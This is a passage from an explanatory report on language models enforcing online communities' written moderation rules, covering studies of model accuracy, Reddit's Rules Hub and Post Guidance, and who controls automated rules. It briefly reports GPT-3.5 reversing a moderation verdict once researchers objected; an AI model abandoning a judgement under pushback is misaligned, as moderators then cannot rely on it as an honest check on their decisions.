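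On an even split, a coin toss gets a macro-F1 of about 0.5, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.33.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
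| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

No model did meaningfully better than chance on disputes among human moderators. The models also did poorly on human decisions to which no moderator objected, where 0.61 is a low score. This suggests that disagreement among moderators was not the main obstacle, since the models should then have done well on the undisputed decisions.

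A more likely obstacle is that they saw each comment without its thread and knew nothing about the writer. Most of the moderators in the survey said they looked for information about the writer. In one removed comment, the writer was pleased that things were "on our way back up" and mentioned buying during quiet spells at work. Neither a person nor a model could guess from the comment alone why a moderator deleted it. Supplying the thread might not be enough, since Claude Haiku did no better when Yue and Vance showed it the parent comment, but the test didn't measure how well a model would do with the information moderators use.

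The last action is also a questionable standard for judging models. A bot removed one comment that called a woman a whore and predicted that she would be hanged, but a human moderator restored it, so the study would have counted a model as wrong for removing it. This standard may also partly explain the low scores on undisputed bot decisions. If AutoModerator deleted a harmless comment for containing "idiot" and nobody noticed, the study would have counted a model as wrong for approving it.

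Human moderators would also have done poorly on this test. In a dispute with only two actions, the second reverses the first, so the first moderator always counts as wrong and the second as right. A moderator picked at random from the pair would therefore be right half the time, about as often as a model that performs at chance. A fair comparison would require other moderators from the same community to judge the cases without knowing their colleagues' decisions.

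None of the models was its maker's most capable at the time, and the newest with a stated date, GPT-5 Mini, is from August 2025, but this matters less than one might think. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did better on human disputes, but only reached chance level. On undisputed human decisions, size made almost no difference. A stronger model might use the rules better, but it still wouldn't see the thread.

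Agreement between Llama 70B and moderators also varied by subreddit. In disputed cases, the researchers estimated that the model matched an individual moderator's action about 53% of the time at baseline, with a range from 46% in communities one standard deviation below the average to 60% in those one standard deviation above it. The model had every community's written rules, so part of this variation probably comes from customs that the rules leave out.

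### Whether disputed comments are inherently harder

The published abstract of *The Gray Area* calls the effort to improve models for such cases "unpromising", on the ground that the cases are inherently harder. The evidence is a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI), which shows how much a comment's text helps a particular kind of classifier predict the final decision:

PVI = log₂ p(decision given the text) − log₂ p(decision)

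The first probability is the one the classifier assigns to the actual decision when given the comment's text. The second is the one it assigns without the text, which is about 0.5 when the two outcomes are equally common. If the text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, PVI is 0.68. PVI is 0 if the text leaves the probability unchanged and negative if the text lowers it. The comment about buying at work scored −2.41, so the classifier gave its removal a probability of about 9%.

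The researchers calculated PVI with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they trained on the moderators' decisions and tested on cases it had not seen. Disputes among people had lower scores than undisputed human decisions at almost every point in the distribution, while disputes involving bots had higher scores. This fits the table, in which the models did nearly as well on disputes with bots as on undisputed human decisions. It also fits the logged examples, since "entrenched" is easy to judge for a reader who understands the sentence. Language models could therefore help check keyword filters, although a macro-F1 of 0.6 is too low for these models to restore comments without review.

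PVI can't establish that a case is inherently hard, however, because the score depends on the classifier and the information it is given. Undisputed bot decisions also had low scores, and some of them probably depended on things outside the text, such as the age of the account. The researchers tried to exclude such removals but acknowledge that some may remain. A record of where a brigader came from could make their innocent-looking comment easy to judge. A joke that two moderators understand differently after reading the whole thread would stay hard, and the study doesn't show how many disputes are of each type.

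The researchers recommend sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to a more experienced one. Some teams already do this informally. Moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey described skipping reports they were unsure about and leaving them for a colleague. To route cases automatically, a forum's software would have to predict which ones moderators would disagree about. The recorded reasons offer a rough guide. The forum could let a filter check title lengths and ask for a second opinion on suspected trolling, though this would double the number of human decisions needed for each comment sent for a second opinion.

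## Language models asked to apply a community's written rules

The six models in *The Gray Area* did poorly even though they had each subreddit's written rules. Researchers have tried the same method, called policy-as-prompt, with other models and communities, and some have studied what written rules leave out.

### From a rule to a verdict

Besides the rules and the post, the prompt usually describes the community and asks for a reason as well as a verdict. For an invented cycling forum, it might read:

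> You help moderate a forum for amateur cyclists. Its rules are: 1. Be civil. 2. No selling. 3. Keep arguments about helmets in the weekly thread. Here is a new post: "Only an idiot takes that hill without brakes. I have the scars." Decide whether to keep or remove it, name any rule it breaks, and give your reason in one sentence.

The model might output "Remove. Rule 1: the writer calls other cyclists idiots" or "Keep. The writer is joking about their own accident." Most moderators would prefer the second answer, but the first is just as fluent and is also based on words in the post, so a moderator clearing a queue quickly could easily accept it.

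Challenging the model's verdict may not help. For *LLM-Mod* (2024), Mahi Kolla and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, apply the rules of r/Jokes to a pun about working "8 hours gay" instead of eight hours straight. GPT-3.5 classified the joke as targeting gay people, but reversed its verdict when the researchers replied that the joke didn't discriminate against anyone. They were probably right about the joke, but a model that changes its answer when a moderator objects is a poor check on that moderator's judgement.

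### The first tests, on GPT-3.5

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and 1,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017. In the median subreddit, moderators had removed 83% of the comments GPT-3.5 flagged, but GPT-3.5 flagged only 40% of the removed comments.

Kolla and colleagues found almost the same gap with 744 posts. GPT-3.5 accepted 554 of the 600 acceptable posts but caught only 62 of the 144 violations. It correctly identified a question about what Alexander the Great would have conquered next as a hypothetical, which r/AskHistorians bans. But it accepted a post on r/changemyview that reported a friend's opinion, though members there must argue for a view they hold themselves. The choice of posts probably widened the gap, because the acceptable posts were popular ones that moderators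 had left up, while the researchers had picked or written violations that keywords would not reveal.

| Test | Acceptable posts left alone | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version (Kumar and colleagues) | about 79% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version (Kumar and colleagues) | about 92% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 (*LLM-Mod*) | 92% | 43% |

The two approximate figures follow from the median precision and recall. The first two rows come from the same prompts and comments. A forum that switched from the March version to the June version would have caught over a third fewer violations and wrongly flagged far fewer acceptable comments, without changing its rules.

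Results also varied between communities. On r/movies, GPT-3.5 agreed with moderators on about 82% of comments. On r/askscience, where moderators remove answers that fall short of an expert standard, it caught only 11% of violations. Kumar and colleagues give its accuracy there as 38.5%, but this can't be right for a balanced sample, because a recall of 11% and the precision they report (87%) imply an accuracy of about 55%.

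These tests compared old decisions with current rules, so some of the misses may have involved rules that had since changed. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by following new comments on 62 of the subreddits for five weeks in late 2023. Moderators removed an average of 2% of comments. GPT-3.5's recall fell to 29% and its precision to 6.2%.

Precision fell mostly because violations are rare. With the new recall and the balanced test's false positive rate of about 8%, precision would be about 7% on a forum where 2% of comments are violations. But some of the "acceptable" comments were surely violations that nobody had noticed. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier trial of Crossmod, a tool trained on removals from many subreddits, in which moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that were still up.

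Kumar and colleagues then retested GPT-3.5 on 4,131 replies it had misjudged, this time including the parent comment. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. They retested only comments the model had got wrong, so they could not tell whether adding the parent comment would also have turned some correct decisions into mistakes.

### When the model may be right

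A model that disagrees with a moderator is sometimes right. Two of Kumar's raters reviewed 244 comments on which GPT-3.5 had disagreed with the moderators of r/worldnews, a subreddit whose few rules for comments ban personal attacks and hate speech. They sided with the model on 48% of the comments it had flagged but moderators had left up, including "Lol you're a fucking idiot". They sided with it on only 16% of the comments that moderators had removed but it had not flagged. About half of those misses were personal attacks, including one that called another user a moron.

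Students at Stanford University had a similar experience. In a course on online abuse, groups of five each built a bot for the chat platform Discord to detect one kind of harm, such as cyberbullying, hate speech or scams. *Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom* (Grossman, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 of the 161 students who took the course in 2024. They came from 12 groups. Eight of these had used an OpenAI model, and others had tried Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Llama or Mistral.

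The students were mostly impressed. When they reviewed posts that the model had labelled differently from them, they often decided that its label was defensible. One said that "the model was also right", which suggests that some of these posts had two reasonable answers.

The students knew the model's answer when they looked again, though, and Kumar's raters presumably did too. People may agree too readily with a verdict when they have just read a plausible reason for it. A fairer test would show reviewers both decisions without telling them which came from the model. The students were also volunteers judging their own projects, often on data with far more abuse than a real forum has.

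Even so, both studies support using a model to flag decisions that moderators might want to reconsider. A moderator who accidentally left up an obvious insult would probably welcome the reminder.

Some of the student bots were also better at avoiding false positives than at catching violations. A scam detector built on GPT-4o had a precision of 90% and a recall of 58%. But students wrote their prompts with either precision or recall in mind, and the cyberbullying group chose precision so that its imaginary moderators would have fewer wrong flags to check. The gap in the early tests may therefore partly reflect how cautious the instructions and the model were, rather than what the model could recognise.

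### What the written rules leave out

Some rules depend on facts that the post doesn't contain. r/Minecraft's rule on self-promotion, quoted in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), allows moderators to remove posts after "excessive self-promotion, at the discretion of the mod team". A single post can't be excessive, so whoever applies the rule has to look at what else the user has posted and decide how much is too much. The same rule restricts outside links from new users, so enforcing it also requires knowing whether the user is new.

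A forum could supply much of this information, but extra context helped only a little in a large test. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 comments from 1,989 subreddits. A moderator had replied to each comment, naming the rule it broke. They paired each one with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply. The model had to pick the broken rule from the subreddit's full list or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering that no rule was broken would score 50%.

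OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 55.0% when given only the comment and the rules. It scored 57.6% when also given the thread, the original post, its images and labels showing who was speaking. The labels didn't include anyone's history on the subreddit, so the test doesn't show how much that history would help.

GPT-5.2 did best on civility rules, at 69%, and worst on rules against low-effort comments, at 43%. This is encouraging for a forum that mainly wants to stop insults. The scoring was also stricter than a forum would need. In one example from r/santamonica, a user told another "You must work for Dell", meaning the billionaire behind a disputed hotel project, and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors", which counted as a mistake even though it would have led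 to the same removal.

Other criteria aren't written down. To find them, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (*Decoding the Rule Book*, 2025) trained a separate model on each subreddit's past removals. Each model scored two parts of a comment separately, then combined the scores to predict whether moderators had removed it. After training, it could score a short phrase by itself, so the researchers could list the phrases each community's moderators seemed to dislike.

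On r/Games, the names of some games and companies had unusually high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which a newcomer would hardly expect from a rule against low-quality comments. Communities also differed in what they meant by "be civil" and which kinds of personal attacks they tolerated. Phrases such as "you are an idiot" scored an average of 0.84 across subreddits, while milder put-downs such as "you have no idea" averaged 0.56.

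The word "mod" had a score above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. The researchers had chatbots write 50 harmless sentences containing it, and 16 of 60 trained models flagged all of them. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". The 90% figure overstates the real removal rate, because half of all comments in the data were removals. On a forum that removes 5% of its comments, it would correspond to removing about a third of those that mention "mod", which is still high for such an ordinary word.

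Moderators also apply their written rules unevenly, as the insults left up on r/worldnews show, so a model that followed those rules perfectly would still be marked wrong when its decisions differed from theirs.

A community's written rules also mostly cover what it forbids. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise what communities like, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had vote scores in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the rest came from the bottom 70%. Prompted OpenAI models did poorly. The best of them, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with the community's description and the parent comment. The researchers examined 150 of its mistakes and found that it tended to reject short jokes as low effort and casual swearing as unprofessional.

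With plain prompts, off-the-shelf models missed more than 80% of the popular comments. The prompt probably contributed to this, since the question was whether a comment was in the top 5%, and a model that interpreted it literally would rarely answer yes. Votes also reflect timing and popularity, and a comment with few votes may be acceptable. The study therefore can't show how often GPT-4o would wrongly remove posts. But a model that mistakes a community's usual humour for poor behaviour is likely to enforce a vague civility rule too strictly.

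### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can alter the verdict on a particular post, but they don't always change overall accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues added Reddit's general etiquette to GPT-3.5's instructions, or told it to think step by step, its F1 scores on three subreddits changed by no more than 0.02. *The Gray Area* tried 11 versions of its prompt on four open models and found that larger models were less sensitive to the differences.

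Defining toxicity in the prompt has a much larger effect. In a separate test on 1,000 comments, half of them toxic, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate toxicity with and without a definition. Without one, its recall fell from 84% to 13%, while its precision rose from 69% to 85%. The model evidently applied the word "toxic" much more narrowly than the researchers intended.

Examples in the prompt can unintentionally narrow a rule. One Stanford student found that a model given a few examples of bullying might enforce the policy only against those, and concluded that one should "either specify everything or nothing". Students also found that a prompt that worked for one model could fail with another. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy Driven Content Classification*, written by former heads of safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, recommends formatting and ordering the policy carefully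 for similar reasons.

Written exceptions seem to be especially useful. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky in different amounts of detail. Given only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Rules that spelled out what each category did and did not cover roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%.

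Whoever edits the prompt therefore has considerable power over the forum. But the other moderators can check an edit by running the old and new prompts on the same posts and reading every post whose verdict changed.

### Learning from past decisions

If the written rules are incomplete, the forum's past decisions should contain some of what is missing. The simplest way to use them is to add similar old cases to the prompt. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tried this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* with Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions like a language model but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. For each comment from *PluRule*, the prompt included the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit and the decisions on them.

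In six large communities, using past cases raised Jev's accuracy at choosing the right rule, or correctly choosing none, from 52.7% to 65.1%. Jev named the correct rule for 62% of violations, up from 37%, and still left about as many acceptable comments alone. On the full test set, which covers nearly 2,000 communities, its accuracy rose by only 5.2 percentage points. Fewer than half of those communities had any past cases in the training data, so a small or new forum can expect less help from them. Laya gained 1.4 points on the full test set but lost as much in the six communities, so a forum can't assume that past cases will help every model.

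Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a forum's past decisions. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, on 10,000 comments from each of seven subreddits. The fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo models had an average F1 score of 0.76 across the seven, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, a much larger model that had only a prompt. The difference was greatest on subreddits with unusual standards. On r/AskHistorians the scores were 0.77 and 0.38, but on r/politics they were 0.78 and 0.72.

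A new forum has no past decisions to learn from, so the researchers also tested a system that uses models trained on other communities. It compares a new comment with those from the seven subreddits, then combines the models' votes, giving more weight to models trained on the subreddits with the most similar comments. On 30 subreddits not used in training, the best version scored 0.72, against 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. A single Mistral-Nemo model trained on all seven subreddits scored 0.66, so keeping the communities' standards separate improved the score.

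GPT-4o then turns the votes into a short explanation. One sample recommends human review because only two of five models agreed, and highlights the words "go back to your country". The researchers checked 120 explanations and found that all reported the votes faithfully. Such an explanation alerts a moderator to a close decision, but it doesn't establish that the comment broke the rule.

The table collects the measured gains. The tests used different comments and scores, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

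| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding written rules to the subreddit's name (Kim and colleagues) | ChatGPT | 0.70 (F1) | 0.68 |
| Adding the thread and other context (Kachwala and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 55.0% (accuracy) | 57.6% |
| Adding three labelled examples (*VASTU*) | GPT-4o | 0.58 (ranking, chance = 0.5) | 0.60 |
| Adding five similar cases, six communities (Mazzoni and Failla) | Jev | 52.7% (accuracy) | 65.1% |
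| Adding five similar cases, full test set (Mazzoni and Failla) | Jev | 48.4% (accuracy) | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on each subreddit's decisions (*MoMoE*) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 (F1) | 0.69 |

The two ChatGPT prompts in the first row asked different questions, one whether moderators would delete the comment and the other whether the rules prohibited it, so their scores don't show that rules are useless. In some subreddits with distinctive rules, the written list helped considerably. On r/fantasyfootball, which bans threads about a member's own team, it raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48. Neither prompt's average score is impressive, since removing every comment in this balanced test would have scored 0.67. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.81 after fine-tuning on each subreddit's removals.

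Fine-tuning gives the largest and most consistent gains, but some of the gain comes from matching moderators' mistakes and prejudices. The models that flagged every harmless mention of "mod" had learned their communities' habits accurately. Including similar cases in a prompt can pass on the same habits, though a moderator can see those cases and delete a bad one. In *Asking for It*, Samory and Pamfile (2026) offer a way to avoid retraining a model whenever the rules change. They trained small models on moderation logs from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of forums, to pick the broken rule from whatever list the models are given. These models also worked on communities and rules absent from their training data.

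### Results for newer models

In 2026, Majumdar and colleagues tested the most recent general-purpose models in these studies, using Bluesky posts. Human reviewers judged that 2.7% of 1,000 random posts broke the policy. Google's Gemini 3.5 found about two-thirds of these posts, and 55% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found 58%, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own moderation system found just 12% of them and made no false flags.

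Fewer than 30 of the random posts were violations, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. Bluesky's policy covers nudity and gore as well as rudeness and threats, and it is one company's policy for a whole network. The results are still much better than GPT-3.5's 6.2% precision on live Reddit comments, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

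Forums can now buy GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but there appear to be no published tests of these models on communities' own rules. They may well interpret a thread better than GPT-5.2 does, but a forum would still need to supply a user's history or explain an unwritten ban on criticising game companies. A forum can test a new model on its own posts fairly cheaply. Kumar and colleagues paid a little over $200 to run GPT-3.5 once on all their subreddits, or roughly $2 per thousand comments.

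## Reddit's Rules Hub and who controls the rules

On 5 August 2026, Reddit announced that it was building policy-as-prompt moderation into the site. The new tool, Rules Hub, uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, according to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026). Volunteer moderators still write the rules, but Reddit supplies the system that interprets them, so moderators and Reddit now share control over what a rule means.

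### What moderators can set

Moderators choose which rules Rules Hub enforces and what happens when it finds a violation. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that the tool can send the post to the moderators' queue, filter it or remove it. Filtering on Reddit normally hides a post until a moderator approves it. Only removal takes the decision away from people entirely, although a filtered post also stays hidden if nobody reviews it.

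This lets a community treat clear and doubtful cases differently to some extent. Moderators could have the tool remove violations of "No slurs" and only queue violations of "Be civil". But they apparently set one action for each rule, and "Be civil" covers both a death wish and a joke about a dead cactus. To automate only the clear cases, they would have to split that rule in two.

Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, then read logs that show why the system acted. Both are useful, but a test that finds no errors doesn't rule out a false positive rate that would matter on a busy forum. A tool that wrongly flags 1.5% of acceptable comments would still flag none in a test of 200 acceptable old comments about one time in twenty. On a forum with 9,800 acceptable comments a day, it would wrongly remove about 147 daily.

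Moderators of over 700 communities, some of them members of Reddit's Mod Council Network, tried Rules Hub for several months before the announcement. Those communities make up under 1% of the 100,000 or more on the site. The company then opened the tool to all newly created subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026. No one seems to have reported by early December that this release had begun. New subreddits are an odd place to start, because they have no old posts for a preview and no past moderator decisions to compare with the tool's.

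Reddit doesn't appear to have published an error rate for Rules Hub or said how often moderators reverse its decisions, though the logs presumably contain the reversals. A low reversal rate would be weak evidence of accuracy, as it is for AutoModerator, because moderators may never have reviewed the removals they didn't reverse.

### Reddit's case and the moderators' objections

Reddit argues, in part, that a language model can handle context that a keyword filter cannot. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that moderators would spend less time writing patterns and maintaining word lists. AutoModerator's errors, such as the removal over "entrenched", support this part of the argument.

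The company also wants to help newcomers. Many subreddits automatically remove posts from accounts that are new or have little karma, Reddit's score for how well other users receive someone's contributions. Reddit complains that new users face "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds", along with unclear removals (Stuff, 2026). It hopes better tools will let communities rely less on such thresholds.

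A hypothetical example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a subreddit gets 100 posts a day from accounts less than a week old, and 30 are spam or abuse. A filter on account age would block all 100, including the 70 acceptable posts. A model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would block 27 of the 30 bad posts and only three or four good ones. Its precision would be close to 90%, far higher than on ordinary comments, because so many of these posts are violations.

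The example's weakness is that account age contains information that the text of a post may not. Someone who opens a new account to evade a ban can write a polite first post. Scott similarly points out in *Reddit mods*, a news brief, that the barrier that frustrates a genuine newcomer also stops a returning troll. Reddit says it is also improving its detection of misuse, and the case for lowering the barriers depends on that work at least as much as on Rules Hub.

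Moderators objected in r/modnews, where Reddit posts announcements for them. One wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, according to Scott, whose account of the thread is second-hand. Reddit's vice-president of community reportedly replied that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator yet, but that Reddit still aimed to move communities over.

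The count of two rules out of eight comes from one moderator in one community, so it can't serve as an estimate for the whole site. It also measures how many rules the tool covers, not how well it enforces them. If those two were the rules against insults and hate speech, the tool might do most of what a civility team wanted. But enforcing some other rules, such as one against excessive self-promotion, requires a user's posting history, and a community can't give up AutoModerator while such rules still depend on it. Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

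Some of the resistance dates from 2023, when Reddit began charging for access to its API, the connection through which outside programs read and act on the site. The charges forced popular third-party apps to shut down and set off a site-wide protest. Scott recalls that Reddit also called its moderators "landed gentry" that year. Moderators who remember this have grounds to ask what Reddit will change next, even if the current tool is optional.

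### Post Guidance: a warning before posting

Rules Hub acts on posts that people have already submitted. Reddit also has a tool called Post Guidance that acts earlier, and the evidence about it is much better. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested the tool. Two of the researchers worked at Reddit during the project.

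Moderators write Post Guidance rules in advance, and the software checks a draft against them as the user types. The version in the experiment used only keywords and patterns. A rule could show a message, block the user from submitting the post, or both. On r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and the software can block a title without one. In another community, if a draft contained words related to tech support, a rule warned the user that the community didn't allow tech support questions.

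The experiment covered 33 subreddits whose moderators had volunteered or accepted an invitation and had written at least two rules. Between 24 July and 28 August 2023, it included everyone who began drafting a post there on the desktop site, except users of the site's oldest version. The software randomly assigned half of them to see Post Guidance. The researchers then followed each of the 97,616 users for 28 days.

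| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with Post Guidance submitted about 7,000 fewer posts, yet about 1,260 more of their posts stayed up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put this increase at 5.8%, though their counts imply a little over 5%. The margin of error runs from 0.6% to 11.2%, so the effect could be very small. The 34.9% fall in AutoModerator's removals is much more certain. Posts written with Post Guidance also attracted 36% more upvotes and 29% more comments. These posts competed for attention with posts written without it, so the gains would probably shrink if everyone had the tool.

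The effect on moderators' work is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Users reported 9.4% fewer posts, which saved moderators some reviewing, but moderators removed about as many posts and comments by hand as before. Among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with Post Guidance. The researchers suspect that some users learned from the messages which word to disguise. The 17.7% figure is weaker evidence than the main results because Post Guidance itself affected who submitted a post.

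Newcomers benefited about as much as regular members. This is relevant to Reddit's argument about invisible barriers, because a message that appears during drafting shows users at least one barrier while they can still do something about it. But the tool did not bring people back more often, as users in both groups visited, voted and contributed on about the same number of days.

Post Guidance is evidence for software that helps people follow rules and leaves the harder decisions to them. The evidence is limited because some of the rules blocked posts outright, and the study doesn't separate blocks from warnings. The study also doesn't test civility. A pattern can check for a question mark, but the researchers give "be kind" as an example of a rule it can't enforce. They cite two studies that come closer to testing civility. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, people became more civil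 when a tool indicated that their conversation might be going wrong. Katsaros and colleagues found that asking Twitter users to reconsider offensive tweets reduced the number of offensive tweets they wrote later.

A language model could extend Post Guidance to rules about tone, and Reddit plans to use a successor to Post Guidance for posts and comments alongside Rules Hub. There is a strong reason to try warnings first, since a mistaken warning delays the writer by only a few seconds, while a mistaken removal takes down the post. But mistaken warnings would affect some writers more than others if the model misread dialect. Speakers of African American English could get repeated prompts to rewrite acceptable sentences in someone else's English, and some would give up before posting anything. Moderators wouldn't see those abandoned drafts in a log of removals.

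### Who controls each part of a rule

Control over an automated rule has at least five parts: writing the rule, choosing the model, writing the model's hidden instructions, setting the threshold, and changing any of these later. Hidden instructions are whatever the operator tells the model besides the rule, such as how to treat quoted insults or unclear cases.

| Part of the rule | AutoModerator | Rules Hub |
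|---|---|---|
| Text | Moderators, as words and patterns | Moderators, in plain language |
| Model | None | Reddit |
| Hidden instructions | None | Reddit, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Threshold | None for a keyword, which matches or doesn't | Probably Reddit, while moderators choose the action |
| Later changes | Moderators, unless Reddit changes the tool | Moderators for the text and action, Reddit for the rest |

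The text of an AutoModerator rule fully determines what counts as a violation, so moderators can work out in advance what it will catch, even if the rule is crude. In Rules Hub, the text is only part of the test, and moderators can't see the rest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this trade-off when they suggested adding language models to Post Guidance, warning that community leaders might lose the fine control that simple patterns give them.

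The hidden parts matter most for vague rules. "Be civil" would cover threats and open abuse if Reddit instructed the model to act only on unmistakable violations, but it would also cover teasing if Reddit instructed the model to flag anything a reader might find hurtful. This is a realistic worry, given how much a definition of toxicity in the prompt changed GPT-3.5's verdicts. A community can protect itself by writing a longer rule that spells out its exceptions, but its moderators would first have to notice what the model was getting wrong.

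Communities also risk becoming more alike. Hundreds of subreddits have some version of "Be civil", and their moderators have enforced it differently. If they all hand the rule to one model with one set of hidden instructions, they may end up with a single standard of civility that none of them chose. This happened to some extent with Perspective's toxicity score. Whether it happens on Reddit depends on how far the model adjusts to each community, and Reddit hasn't published evidence about that.

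Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed in California in 2023, describes its approach to governance as "akin to a democracy" and states that moderators create and enforce their communities' rules. Under Rules Hub, moderators would still create the rules but would share enforcement with the company. The comparison with democracy was already generous, since members can vote posts up and down but generally don't elect the moderators.

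The power to make later changes may prove the most important of the five. Reddit has promised not to alter existing enforcement workflows until it has tested replacements and proved them with moderators. This protects communities from a sudden switch, but it doesn't oblige Reddit to tell them about later model updates. In the same announcement, Reddit further restricts API access and offers outside developers a $1 million programme to help them move to its own platform. The Next Web expects all trusted automation to run inside Reddit's systems eventually, and 9to5Mac takes the announcement as a hint that moderators may have to use the new AI.

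Administrators who run Discourse on their own server can replace a model they dislike, though they have to find and pay for another one. Volunteer moderators on Reddit don't have to do this, but they depend on the company both for the model and for permission to connect a different one.

### The case against governing by prompt

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Anna Neumann and three colleagues argue directly against handing a community's rules to a language model. They argue that even an accurate model would not be enough, because moderators do more than apply written rules. Moderators also discuss borderline posts with each other, hear appeals, and revise the rules as the community's sense of what is acceptable changes. A prompt contains only the outcome of those discussions.

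Their technical point concerns what they call the prompt stack. A language model receives instructions from several parties, and its makers train it to put their own first, then those of the business that deploys it, then the user's. If a moderator writes "Members may quote slurs when reporting abuse", an instruction higher in this ranking could override it, even though the moderator may think it is a firm rule.

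They also predict that communities will lose expertise. Volunteers learn what their members tolerate by applying the rules, and they use that knowledge to improve the rules. If a model applies the rules instead, the volunteers stop learning. The community may then reword its rules so that the model interprets them correctly, until they cover only what the model can enforce. Finally, a model can't be held accountable for its decisions. The four researchers conclude that it should only assist people or supplement their deliberations.

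The argument about the prompt stack applies well to Rules Hub. The model almost certainly receives the moderators' text together with instructions from Reddit, on top of whatever its developer trained it to do. How often these layers conflict is unknown. They probably agree on ordinary insults. Conflict is more likely in communities that use words other people find shocking, such as a forum where drag queens trade slurs.

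The prediction about expertise is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and some of the evidence is against it. AutoModerator and other automated tools already make most of Reddit's removals, and human moderators in one study did more work after their communities adopted bots. Moderators also miss most violations now, so a model would often judge comments that no volunteer would have read. A team that keeps Rules Hub on the queue setting might see more borderline cases than before.

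That defence holds only if moderators think about the cases in the queue. The Next Web cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. That rate would be sensible if 80% of the outputs were right, but a moderator who clears an item every four seconds is unlikely to learn much from the cases. The loss of expertise could be worst in the new subreddits that got Rules Hub first, because some of their founders may never moderate by hand.

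The complaint about two rules out of eight gives some support to the worry about rewording. That subreddit's moderators could keep the other six as they are or rewrite them so the tool can handle them. "No excessive self-promotion" might become "No links to your own work", which is easier to enforce but bans more than the community intended. But a rule that a model can apply consistently may also be clearer to newcomers, and if members can read the same text the model receives, they know more about what is enforced than they did with a private list of banned words.

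Ethnographers found that moderators of healthy online communities put a shared purpose ahead of strict rule-following. One subreddit banned self-promotion but let members share their projects on a "Promo Friday". A UFO discussion group created a separate channel for conflict, with looser rules, so that arguments didn't spread to the rest of the community. A prompt could include both exceptions once someone had thought of them, but the model can't notice that members are tired of arguing and that a separate channel might help. So when Reddit says Rules Hub judges a rule's intent, this can only mean the intent the model infers from the wording, whereas the moderators know what they were trying to achieve when they wrote the rule.

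The argument from accountability is weaker than it looks. AutoModerator can't be held accountable for its decisions either, and few people would insist that a moderator approve every removal of a post whose title lacks a question mark. Communities accept such removals because the rule is clear and a named person wrote it, checks complaints and can undo mistakes. Moderators who let Rules Hub remove posts could take responsibility in the same way. This would be harder to do honestly if they couldn't find out why the model made a decision, or if its behaviour had changed since they tested it.

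### Letting members set the standard

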